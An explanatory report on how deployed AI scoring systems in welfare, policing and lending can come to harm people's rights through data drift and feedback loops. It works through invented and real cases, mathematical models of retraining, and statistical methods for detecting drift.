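# Detecting and preventing harms to rights from drift and feedback loops in deployed AI

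## How an AI system can begin to harm rights after release

Public bodies, banks, employers and courts use AI systems to score people who apply for benefits, loans, jobs or bail. An official, or sometimes a program, then acts on the score. Before release, developers test these systems on records of past cases, and the results hold for people and conditions like those in the records. After release, the people and conditions can change. Decisions based on the scores can also alter the records that developers later use to correct the system. A system that passed every test can therefore begin to treat people unfairly or unlawfully even though nobody has changed its code.

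The result may be a rights harm, meaning an interference with a legally protected right such as non-discrimination, privacy, social security or a fair procedure. The mechanism is easier to follow in an invented example small enough to check by hand.

### A welfare tool over two years

A benefits agency receives 20,000 applications a year, half from men and half from women, and has too few officials to check them all. It installs a tool that estimates how likely each application is to be fraudulent, based only on whether the applicant's earnings over the past year were steady or irregular. The developer trained the tool on applications from a year when officials had checked every one. In that year, 10% of irregular earners and 1% of steady earners had committed fraud. The tool therefore flags the irregular earners, and officials investigate everyone it flags. One in ten applicants has irregular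 earnings, and the rate is the same for men and women.

Drift is a change after release in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome it predicts. Let X stand for the features and Y for the outcome, here fraud or no fraud. P(X) is then the mix of applicants, or how common steady and irregular earners are. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the rate of fraud among applicants of each kind. Their product, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X), describes the whole population. Drift occurs when P(X), P(Y|X) or both change.

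To find out whether the tool treats men and women alike, the agency needs a disparity measure, a number that compares groups. A common one is the false positive rate gap. A group's false positive rate is the share of its honest applicants whom the tool flags, and the gap is one group's rate minus the other's. A stricter test, equalised odds, also requires equal true positive rates (the share of real frauds flagged), as Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Ferrara warns that such measures are noisy in small groups. Among 100 honest applicants, a true rate of 9% can easily produce anything from 4 to 15 flags by chance.

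The example runs as follows, with all figures at yearly rates.

| Date | Honest men flagged | Honest women flagged | Gap | Investigations that find fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 900 of 9,810 (9%) | 900 of 9,810 (9%) | 0 points | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Month 12 | 900 of 9,810 (9%) | 2,700 of 9,630 (28%) | 19 points | 400 of 4,000 (10%) |
| Month 18 | 980 of 9,620 (10%) | 2,940 of 9,660 (30%) | 20 points | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
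| Month 24, after retraining | 980 of 9,620 (10%) | 2,940 of 9,660 (30%) | 20 points | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |

During the first year, several care and cleaning firms, whose staff are mostly women, move to on-call contracts. The share of women applicants with irregular earnings rises from 10% to 30%. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. Irregular earners are as likely to commit fraud as before, so the tool's estimates are still correct and one investigation in ten still finds fraud. Yet 28% of honest women now face an investigation, compared with 9% of honest men, even though the tool has no data on applicants' sex. An agency will not detect this change if it monitors only the share of investigations that find fraud.

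The widening gap is an example of fairness drift, a change over time in how much a system's treatment of groups, or its errors on them, differ, whether or not the system itself changes. A paper on clinical AI, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, uses the term more narrowly, for performance that drifts differently across subpopulations. Whether fairness has drifted can depend on how disparity is measured. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict complications after surgery. Their original pneumonia model's calibration (how well predicted risks match observed ones) became more similar for men and women, while the gap in accuracy between the two groups widened.

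In the second year, the relation between earnings and fraud changes. The agency starts to receive wage data directly from employers, which makes irregular pay hard to hide, and fraud among irregular earners falls from 10% to 2%. Meanwhile, organised fraudsters apply under stolen identities with steady payslips, and fraud among apparently steady earners rises from 1% to 4%. This is concept drift, a change in P(Y|X). The gap between men and women hardly changes, but only 2% of investigations now find fraud, compared with the 3.6% that officials could expect if they chose applications at random.

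Authors define these terms differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) limits concept drift to cases where P(X) stays the same, and adds label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that many writers use "concept drift" and "data drift" interchangeably, and that P(X) and P(Y|X) may change at the same time. Below, concept drift means any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

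At month 24 the agency retrains the tool on its recent investigations, all of which concerned irregular earners. The new records bring the tool's estimate for irregular earners down to 2%, which is correct. They contain nothing on steady earners, so that estimate stays at 1%, although the true figure is now 4%. The tool therefore still ranks irregular earners as the greater risk and flags the same people. If the agency then tests the retrained tool on its investigated cases, it will find the predictions accurate.

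The agency knows outcomes only for the cases that it or its tool selected for action, a problem called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime if released. Similarly, lenders see repayment only from people they lent to. Retraining alone does not fix this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the correct model as the set of possible models allows, even if the population never changes.

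The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. The department paid 1.4 million of these advances in the year to March 2025, and the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers that year. The model referred requests from non-UK nationals to an official 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals, while officials refused the referred requests of both groups at about the same rate. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 to an official 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct.

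As in the invented example, the gap by nationality has no obvious source among the inputs. The IMA (2026), a British watchdog for citizens' rights, reported after a visit that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. DWP's figures cover a single year, so they do not show whether the gaps existed at release or grew afterwards. They are also ratios rather than false positive rates, and the department withholds the scale of the model's use. Unlike the invented agency, however, DWP sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk, so it also has outcomes for people the model did not flag.

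### Where a feedback loop can close

The retraining at month 24 closed a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter its own later inputs, its training data or the people it judges. There are several kinds of loop, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops by the part of the process that a decision affects.

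| Loop | What the decision changes | In the welfare example | Needs outcomes reused for training or validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies next time | Honest women stop applying after an investigation | No |
| Individual | People's real circumstances | A delayed payment pushes a family into debt and casual work | No |
| Feature | What the file says about them | A past investigation stays on file and raises the next score | No |
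| ML model | Which cases enter the data | Only investigated applications receive an outcome | Yes |
| Outcome | The outcome itself, before anyone records it | Under the strain of an investigation an applicant misses a reporting deadline, and officials record fraud | Yes |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. Pagan and colleagues separate them by whether the decision changes the person or only the measurements of that person. College admissions create an individual loop when a student learns more in order to get in, and a feature loop when the student only practises for the entrance test. Their example of the outcome loop is a lender that rates a borrower as risky and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

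People may also act strategically to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. The term covers honest people as well as cheats. A woman who turns down extra shifts to keep her earnings steady is in an adversarial individual loop. The fraudsters with steady payslips may be in an adversarial feature loop, if they chose those payslips to get past the tool. In that case, the agency's own decisions caused the concept drift of the second year, and another round of retraining could lead fraudsters to change tactics again.

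The last column of the table matters for regulation because freezing a tool, so that nobody retrains it, protects it from only some feedback. Suppose a more elaborate version of the tool flags every score above 50 and adds ten points for any past investigation. An applicant scores 52, and officials investigate and clear her. A year later, a steadier job takes six points off her score. She would now pass with 46, but the first investigation adds ten points, and her score of 56 triggers a second investigation even though the code has not changed. Sampling and individual loops can also occur with a frozen tool. Even the ML model loop can return through validation, if the agency judges the tool only by the cases it investigated.

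Feedback loops can reduce harm as well as cause it, depending on how their parts connect. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a feature loop gradually removed an error that had disadvantaged one group, because each decision produced better information about that group's members.

### Why a rights harm is more than a loss of accuracy

Recital 58 of the EU AI Act lists rights that tools for granting, refusing or reclaiming benefits may infringe, including social protection, non-discrimination, human dignity and an effective remedy. An investigator who goes through an applicant's bank statements also affects that person's privacy. Accuracy is averaged over many cases, but these rights belong to individuals, so 19,999 good decisions do not make up for one wrong flag that stops the payment a family lives on.

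A Finnish case shows how a statistical method can be unlawful when a company applies it to an individual. A credit company refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the score drew on gender, age, language and place of residence, and the company had not assessed the man's own finances. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of €100,000. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company had conceded that such scores can differ significantly from the individual applicant's profile. The complaint concerned the grounds of the decision and the lack of any individual assessment, so better average accuracy would not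 have resolved it.

Accuracy still affects whether an interference with rights is lawful, because drift can remove the justification for it. At month 12 of the welfare example, women carry most of the burden even though the tool's estimates are all correct. EU equality law treats a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination unless it is objectively justified. While one investigation in ten finds fraud, the agency has at least an argument for justification. If the rate falls to one in fifty, below what a random draw would give, that argument is hard to sustain, even though the number of honest women under investigation has barely risen.

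A person harmed by an AI system may never find out. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, reports that older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to provide extra evidence for their claims to Universal Credit advances. A claimant asked for this evidence cannot know that others in the same position were not asked. The official may not know the reason for the request either. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not tell staff when the model has made a referral, as a precaution against bias, according to its December 2025 record *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP itself could measure only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

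DWP concluded that there were minimal concerns of discrimination, arguing that an official decides every flagged case and that flagged requests approved by officials had a median delay of one day. This counts in the model's favour, because a short check is a lesser interference than a refusal. However, the median does not show the longest waits, and it excludes anyone whom an official wrongly refused. DWP decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities and then repeat the analysis. The repeat analysis is needed because Davis and colleagues found that updating a model closed gaps between groups in some cases and widened them in others.

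### Product standards and approval before release

EU product law relies heavily on product standards, which are technical documents that set out what a product must do and how to test it. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI Act extends this system from health and safety to fundamental rights. Most duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as the benefits agency. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If a provider meets a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities presume that its system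 meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). For most uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including benefits, the provider certifies its own system before release.

This works well for a product that behaves the same way in use as in the laboratory, such as a ladder that can hold 150 kilograms. But the welfare tool's gap of zero depended on that year's applicants as well as on the tool, and it no longer held when the applicants changed. A test on past records also cannot include the feedback loops, which begin only once officials act on the scores. A developer can simulate the loops, but must guess how people will respond. Many providers are not yet looking for harms to rights. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025) reports on interviews with providers and deployers of potentially high-risk systems,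 none of whom assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way.

The EU AI Act asks all providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, the planned collection and review of data on how a system performs after release. Recital 155 calls this key for systems that continue to "learn" in use, but the Act is right to include other high-risk systems, because changes around a tool can cause harm even when the tool itself stays the same. How well monitoring protects people depends on its false alarm rate, which is how often it signals a change when none has occurred, and its detection delay, which is the time or number of cases between the start of a change and the alarm. In the welfare example, at the level reached by month 12, each month of delay puts about 150 more honest women under investigation than the tool would have flagged at release.

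## Mathematical models of feedback loops

A system in a feedback loop can move to an extreme, settle somewhere in between, or swing back and forth. The result depends on how strongly the system's decisions affect its later data, and simple mathematical models describe this relationship exactly. Most of this work concerns policing, lending and online services, but it applies equally to the welfare tool, which the agency retrained only on people it had flagged.

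### Patrols that create their own evidence

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that sends police to places with many recorded crimes. In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball from an urn and patrols A if it is red or B if it is black. The officer puts the ball back and, after discovering a crime that day, adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the current estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the next patrol goes there. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would equal its share of crime.

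The model's assumptions favor the software. In the model, an officer who visits an area discovers crime at the area's true rate and has no prejudice about whom to stop or what to write down, so any error comes from the choice of where to go.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so each should receive half the patrols. The share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share will probably be within ten points of 60%, and with 600 and 400, within about three points. A larger archive of past records therefore makes an old imbalance more likely to persist. The officer cannot correct it, because a visit to A gives no information about B.

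Now suppose that an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is 0.11n_B / (0.10n_A + 0.11n_B). If the numbers start equal, this chance is 52.4%, which is B's correct share. But once black balls make up 52.4% of the urn, the chance rises to 54.8%, because B now has both the higher crime rate and more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100%.

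That result holds in the limit, which may be very far off. On average, the number of black balls grows as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones. From a start of 100 balls of each colour, B's balls would make up 90% of the urn only after more than three trillion recorded crimes. The loop runs faster if the crime rates differ more, or if old records drop out of the data.

Both conditions held when Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. The areas started with 609 and 379 balls, one for each recorded incident, and every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The simulation used estimates of drug use as the true rates, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to 100%. The first area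 also received all the patrols when the researchers paired it with a randomly chosen area that had only 7 recorded incidents but almost two-thirds as much estimated drug use as the first.

Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer happens to be, and these reports weaken the loop. Suppose that reports follow the true rates and count as much as discoveries. Each area then contributes its reports every day and its discoveries only on days with a patrol. If λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, A's share of patrols x settles where

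x = λ_A(1 + x) / [λ_A(1 + x) + λ_B(2 − x)].

For the two Oakland areas, this gives 60% instead of 56.7%. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, the second area would receive 82% of patrols instead of 75%. The error disappears if the areas have equal crime rates, but a prediction is then of little use to the police.

### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes. If police go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, they will discover nine times as many crimes in A, even if the two areas are identical. The researchers therefore discard each crime discovered in A with probability 0.9 and each crime discovered in B with probability 0.1. If both areas have crime rate λ, A now adds an average of 0.9 × λ × 0.1 records a day and B adds 0.1 × λ × 0.9, which are equal. In the Oakland simulations, this rule brought the patrols close to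 the correct shares.

The rule is a form of inverse-probability weighting, a method from survey statistics for samples in which some people were more likely to be selected than others. An analyst can also keep every record instead of dropping some, and weight each one by 1 divided by the probability of collecting it. A crime discovered in A then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 crimes, and one discovered in B counts as 1/0.1, or 10. On average, these weights exactly offset the difference in how often A and B are visited.

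This method works only if every area has some chance of a visit. The invented benefits agency never investigated anyone with steady earnings, so no weights could have corrected its data. The Department for Work and Pensions could use the method because it also checks a random sample of low-risk requests. Rare visits also make the estimates noisy, since a single discovery in B counts ten times.

The method also assumes that recorded crime rates reflect true ones. If officers record twice as many offences per visit in B for the same behaviour, the corrected data will show twice as much crime in B, no matter how long the police collect data. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions. They cite considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and acknowledge that their solution might fail if the assumption doesn't hold.

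They also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial program used by police in Los Angeles and other US cities. PredPol models crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in its area. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the researchers retrained the program daily on the last 180 days of incidents. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. After the researchers filtered the incoming records, the predictions still fluctuated considerably, but around the correct shares. The filter changes only the program's inputs, so police could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

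### When retraining settles down

The urn describes one kind of decision. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory for predictions that influence what they predict. They write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of the model's error on a single case. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

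PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Developers seldom know in advance D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, so they retrain. In each round, they choose the model with the lowest loss on data gathered after the previous model was deployed. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

In a simple example, a police force predicts how many offences an area will record next month. Residents report μ = 10 offences whatever the force does, and the force sends enough patrols to uncover ε more for each offence it predicts. A prediction of θ then leads to 10 + εθ recorded offences, and the force uses that total as its next prediction.

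| Feedback strength ε | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Stays at 10 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5 | Settles at 50 |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | Grows without limit |
| −1 (patrols deter crime) | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |

If retraining converges, it converges to the point where θ = μ + εθ, which is θ = μ/(1 − ε). Each round multiplies the distance to this point by |ε|, so retraining converges only if ε lies between −1 and 1.

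Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, which gives the threshold of 1 in the example.

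Retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, lists no guarantee for such cases. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. With each retraining, the prediction jumps between 0 and 1 and never settles. A fixed cut-off, such as a score above which officials always investigate, can cause sudden jumps of this kind in real data.

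Developers can stabilise a strong feedback loop by adding a penalty on large predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that with squared error and a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, retraining converges whenever ε is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In the example with ε = 1.1, a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the predictions settle at 25 offences a month, well below the 37.5 that the area then records.

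### Why a stable model can be inaccurate or unfair

A model is stable when retraining no longer changes it. A stable model is the best one only for the data that it produces itself, and another model might do better on the data that it would produce. A developer may therefore be wrong to conclude that a model is sound because it is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. For one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, and 75% of tosses come up heads. A model that predicts 83% has a lower average squared error, even though only 77% of tosses come up heads, because the higher prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A lender could similarly reduce its error by making its borrowers' defaults more certain, so low error after release doesn't prove that a system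 serves people well.

When feedback is weak, the stable model is close to the one with the lowest performative risk, under conditions that Perdomo and colleagues specify. When feedback is stronger, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

These results assume that developers see every outcome, but with selective labels they see outcomes only for accepted cases. Valdrighi and colleagues, who proved how far retraining on those cases can go wrong, also propose a remedy. For each rejected person, the developer sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a good outcome, then trains the model against the worst case within those limits. Retraining then keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable model that full data would give. The bound is tighter with fewer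 rejections or narrower limits. In a simulated lending task, the method's results were close to those of retraining with every outcome known.

A stable model can also treat groups unequally even when only the feedback differs between them. Suppose that residents of two areas in the policing example each report 10 offences a month. Patrols uncover 0.5 extra offences per predicted offence in one area and 0.8 in the other, perhaps because more of daily life there takes place on the street. The predictions settle at 20 and 50. Both match the records exactly, so checking accuracy in each area will reveal no problem. Hardt's general formula for the stable prediction is s(x)/(1 − ε(x)), where s(x) is the part of the outcome that the model does not influence and ε(x) is the feedback for people or places of type x. A penalty of δ = 1 would reduce the two predictions to 6.7 and 8.3, narrowing the ratio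 between them without making them equal.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, describe two groups of people with the same qualifications, one of which can spend more effort on improving its scores, for instance through coaching. As the scores rise, the developer raises the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.625 to keep out unqualified applicants. Once the scores and pass mark stop changing, the model correctly classifies everyone in the better-resourced group and about 88% of the other group. All the errors are rejections of qualified people who could not raise their scores enough, and they affect nearly a quarter of the qualified people in that group.

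### Fairness rules and their delayed effects in lending

A fairness rule changes decisions, which then change people's circumstances. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how such rules affect borrowers' later credit scores. In its simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds four-fifths. Applicants between those two levels would benefit on average from loans that the bank refuses.

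Some extra lending to a disadvantaged group therefore helps it. But each further loan to someone with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying lowers the group's average score, and enough of these loans leave the group worse off than no loans at all. The outcome curve, as Liu and colleagues call it, plots the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that receives loans.

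"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compares a bank that only maximises profit with banks that also follow one of two fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, and equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay. Either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equal opportunity can also lead to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than profit maximisation would. The profit-maximising bank never lowers the group's average score, provided that the ratio of the bank's loss from a default to its gain from a repayment is greater than the ratio of the borrower's score drop to score rise in the same two cases.

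Using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. When the ratio was ten to one, the bank lent more cautiously and demographic parity did not lower the average. Equal opportunity did not lower it at either ratio.

These results are not a general argument against fairness rules. The model covers a single round of lending, and a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score. Fairness rules also do harm in a narrower range of conditions when a bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, and such underestimates are one reason to have these rules. In the simulations of *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which covered several rounds, demographic parity first harmed the advantaged group and then led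 both groups to a better position.

Recent theoretical work identifies conditions under which fairness also benefits the lender. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a lender choosing among policies that all look optimal on past data but weight fairness differently. Once a policy that gives fairness little weight is deployed, it can turn out that a fairer one would have left either the lender or the applicants better off without making the other worse off.

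Whether this happens depends on the disadvantaged applicants on whom the lender just breaks even. Suppose fairness means reducing the burden on the worst-off group without lowering any group's acceptance rate. If accepting these marginal applicants leaves them in a position that costs the lender less later than rejecting them would, then every policy that puts less than some minimum weight on fairness is a poor choice. If fairness instead means equal burdens, the lender may have to accept fewer advantaged applicants, and this conclusion also requires that its gain on one group outweigh its loss on the other. On US credit data, policies with small weights on fairness were poor choices when the lender counted only the costs of loans it had made.

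Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender's error count can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy, since people who are unlikely to repay are easier to reject correctly. Monitoring only the lender's accuracy would make this decline in creditworthiness look like an improvement.

Feedback can also ease a conflict between fairness measures. If two groups have different rates of an outcome, such as loan repayment, an imperfect predictor generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable positive predictions for the two groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a two-stage mechanism that avoids this conflict by using incentives to change people's behavior. However, the mechanism requires the institution to treat the groups differently, and Liu and colleagues note that even separate lending thresholds may face legal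 challenges.

### Groups that leave a service

People can also escape a system that works badly for them, and their departure makes it worse for those who remain. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled an online service that its developer retrains on the data of current users. The number of users from group k in the next round is

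λ_k(t + 1) = λ_k(t) × ν(R_k) + b_k,

where λ_k(t) is the current number, R_k is the group's average loss, ν(R_k) is the share who stay at that loss and b_k is the number of newcomers. The developer minimises the average loss over all users, so a smaller group has less influence on the next model.

Even a perfectly fair starting point can be unstable. Suppose two groups of equal size want the values −1 and +1, and the service must offer everyone the same number. Zero serves both equally well. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the next number moves towards it, members of the other group leave a little faster, and the gap widens. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this happens if users are sensitive enough to errors and improving the service for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other. If loss is squared error and the share of users who stay falls exponentially with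 loss, the only other equilibria serve one group perfectly.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can hide the process. Suppose a speech recogniser is right 90% of the time for one half of its users and 60% for the other, or 75% overall. If the second group shrinks to a tenth of users and its accuracy drops to 50%, overall accuracy rises to 86%. People who need a benefit can seldom switch to another provider, but they can stop applying, which is the sampling loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification.

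Hashimoto and colleagues propose that developers use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all moderate reweightings of the data. This method gives more weight to users with high losses. Developers need to know only the smallest share of users that any group might make up, not who belongs to which group. The researchers tested the method on text autocompletion with 1,000 paid online workers, who typed tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, it raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly.

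The workers typed tweets that the researchers had assigned, and the researchers simulated the changes in user numbers over time from the workers' answers. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people with the highest losses need not belong to a group that has suffered discrimination.

The method can also prevent retraining from converging. Jin and colleagues describe a case in which each correction in favour of the worse-served group makes the other group worse off in the next round, so the model alternates between two values indefinitely. They instead propose a penalty on the squared loss of each group, and prove that retraining converges if the feedback is weak enough. A stronger penalty requires weaker feedback. A developer who adds a fairness correction to a regularly retrained system therefore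 needs to check both the gap between groups and whether successive versions still converge.

### From a possible loop to an actual one

A proof can establish that a loop is possible and under which conditions it runs away, settles or harms one group, but not that a particular system meets those conditions. The urn model leads to 100% of patrols in one area if discoveries are the only data, but a police force may also use residents' reports, cap the number of patrols or overrule the software. The lending results depend on how much a default lowers a borrower's score and on what happens to people after a refusal, both of which must be measured for each system.

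Hardt shows that, in the simplest case, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. In the policing example with ε = 0.5, the first three predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5. The prediction rises by 5 and then by 2.5, and dividing the second change by the first gives ε = 0.5. The developer can then calculate that 10 offences a month would be discovered without the model's influence, and that further retraining would move the prediction towards 20.

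The calculation is valid only if nothing else changes between the two rounds. Suppose that residents begin to report 12 offences a month instead of 10 during that time, for reasons unrelated to the police. The third prediction is then 19.5, and the same division gives a feedback strength of 0.9, nearly twice the true value. In this case, the police force cannot separate drift from feedback using only records of predictions and outcomes. It would need evidence from outside the loop, such as a survey of crime victims or patrols sent to areas chosen at random.

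## Statistical theory of drift monitoring

A monitor compares recent data about a system, called the live window, with earlier data, called the reference window. The reference window comes from a period when the system worked acceptably, such as the year before release. The live window might be last month's applications. The monitor summarizes the difference between the windows in a single number, called a statistic, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

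A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but increases the false alarm rate. Similarly, a longer live window gives a steadier statistic but takes longer to fill. The choice of statistic depends on what data the organisation has. Inputs and scores are available immediately, but outcomes may arrive months later or not at all.

### Comparing inputs without outcomes

The population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to check credit scores, sorts cases into bins and compares the share of cases in each. If bin i contains a share r_i of the reference window and l_i of the live window, then

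PSI = Σ (l_i − r_i) × ln(l_i / r_i).

In the first year of the welfare example, the share of all applicants with irregular earnings rises from 10% to 20%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 needs no action and a value over 0.25 indicates a major change, so an agency following it would do nothing. Among women alone, the share rises from 10% to 30% and the PSI is 0.27, a major change by the same rule. The rule also ignores sample size. With ten bins and 100 cases in each window, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

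The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits numerical inputs such as monthly earnings. It compares the share of cases at or below each amount in two windows, and its statistic is the largest difference between those shares. For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold falls from about 6 percentage points with 1,000 cases in each window to 0.6 points with 100,000. In a large system, the test will therefore detect changes too small to matter.

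Both methods normally examine one input at a time. Suppose half of applicants are under 30 and half have irregular earnings, with no connection between the two. If irregular work later becomes confined to the under-30s, neither share changes, and neither method will detect anything. A kernel two-sample test can, because it compares whole cases. The analyst chooses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, and calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

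MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the live window − 2 × average similarity between the windows.

The result is close to zero if cases from different windows resemble each other as much as cases from the same window do. To set the threshold, the analyst shuffles cases between the windows many times, recomputes the result after each shuffle, and finds the value that only 5% of these results exceed.

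All these tests measure change, but a change in inputs need not be harmful. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a website that suddenly records fewer visits from younger users. The same alarm may result from a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless; a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining; or a fault in the data pipeline, which needs repair.

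A change that looks mild can harm a model's accuracy more than one that looks severe. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Moving the digit within the image was arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye, but it reduced the network's accuracy the most.

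Harm can also occur without drift in the inputs. In the second year of the welfare example, the mix of applicants stays the same, so the PSI is zero, but concept drift removes the agency's justification for its investigations.

### Tracking errors once outcomes arrive

When outcomes are available, a monitor can track errors directly. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

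S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k).

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ is the acceptable level and k is a slack that absorbs minor variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the total, S_t, exceeds a limit h. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long good period does not hide a later problem.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applies CUSUM to the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions, with μ = 0.1, k = 0.01 and h = 0.1. If the gap is 0.15 in every window, S_t rises by 0.04 per window and exceeds h in the third. If the gap is 0.12, S_t exceeds h in the eleventh window, and a constant gap of 0.11 never triggers an alarm. Narla tested the monitor only on a simulated shift.

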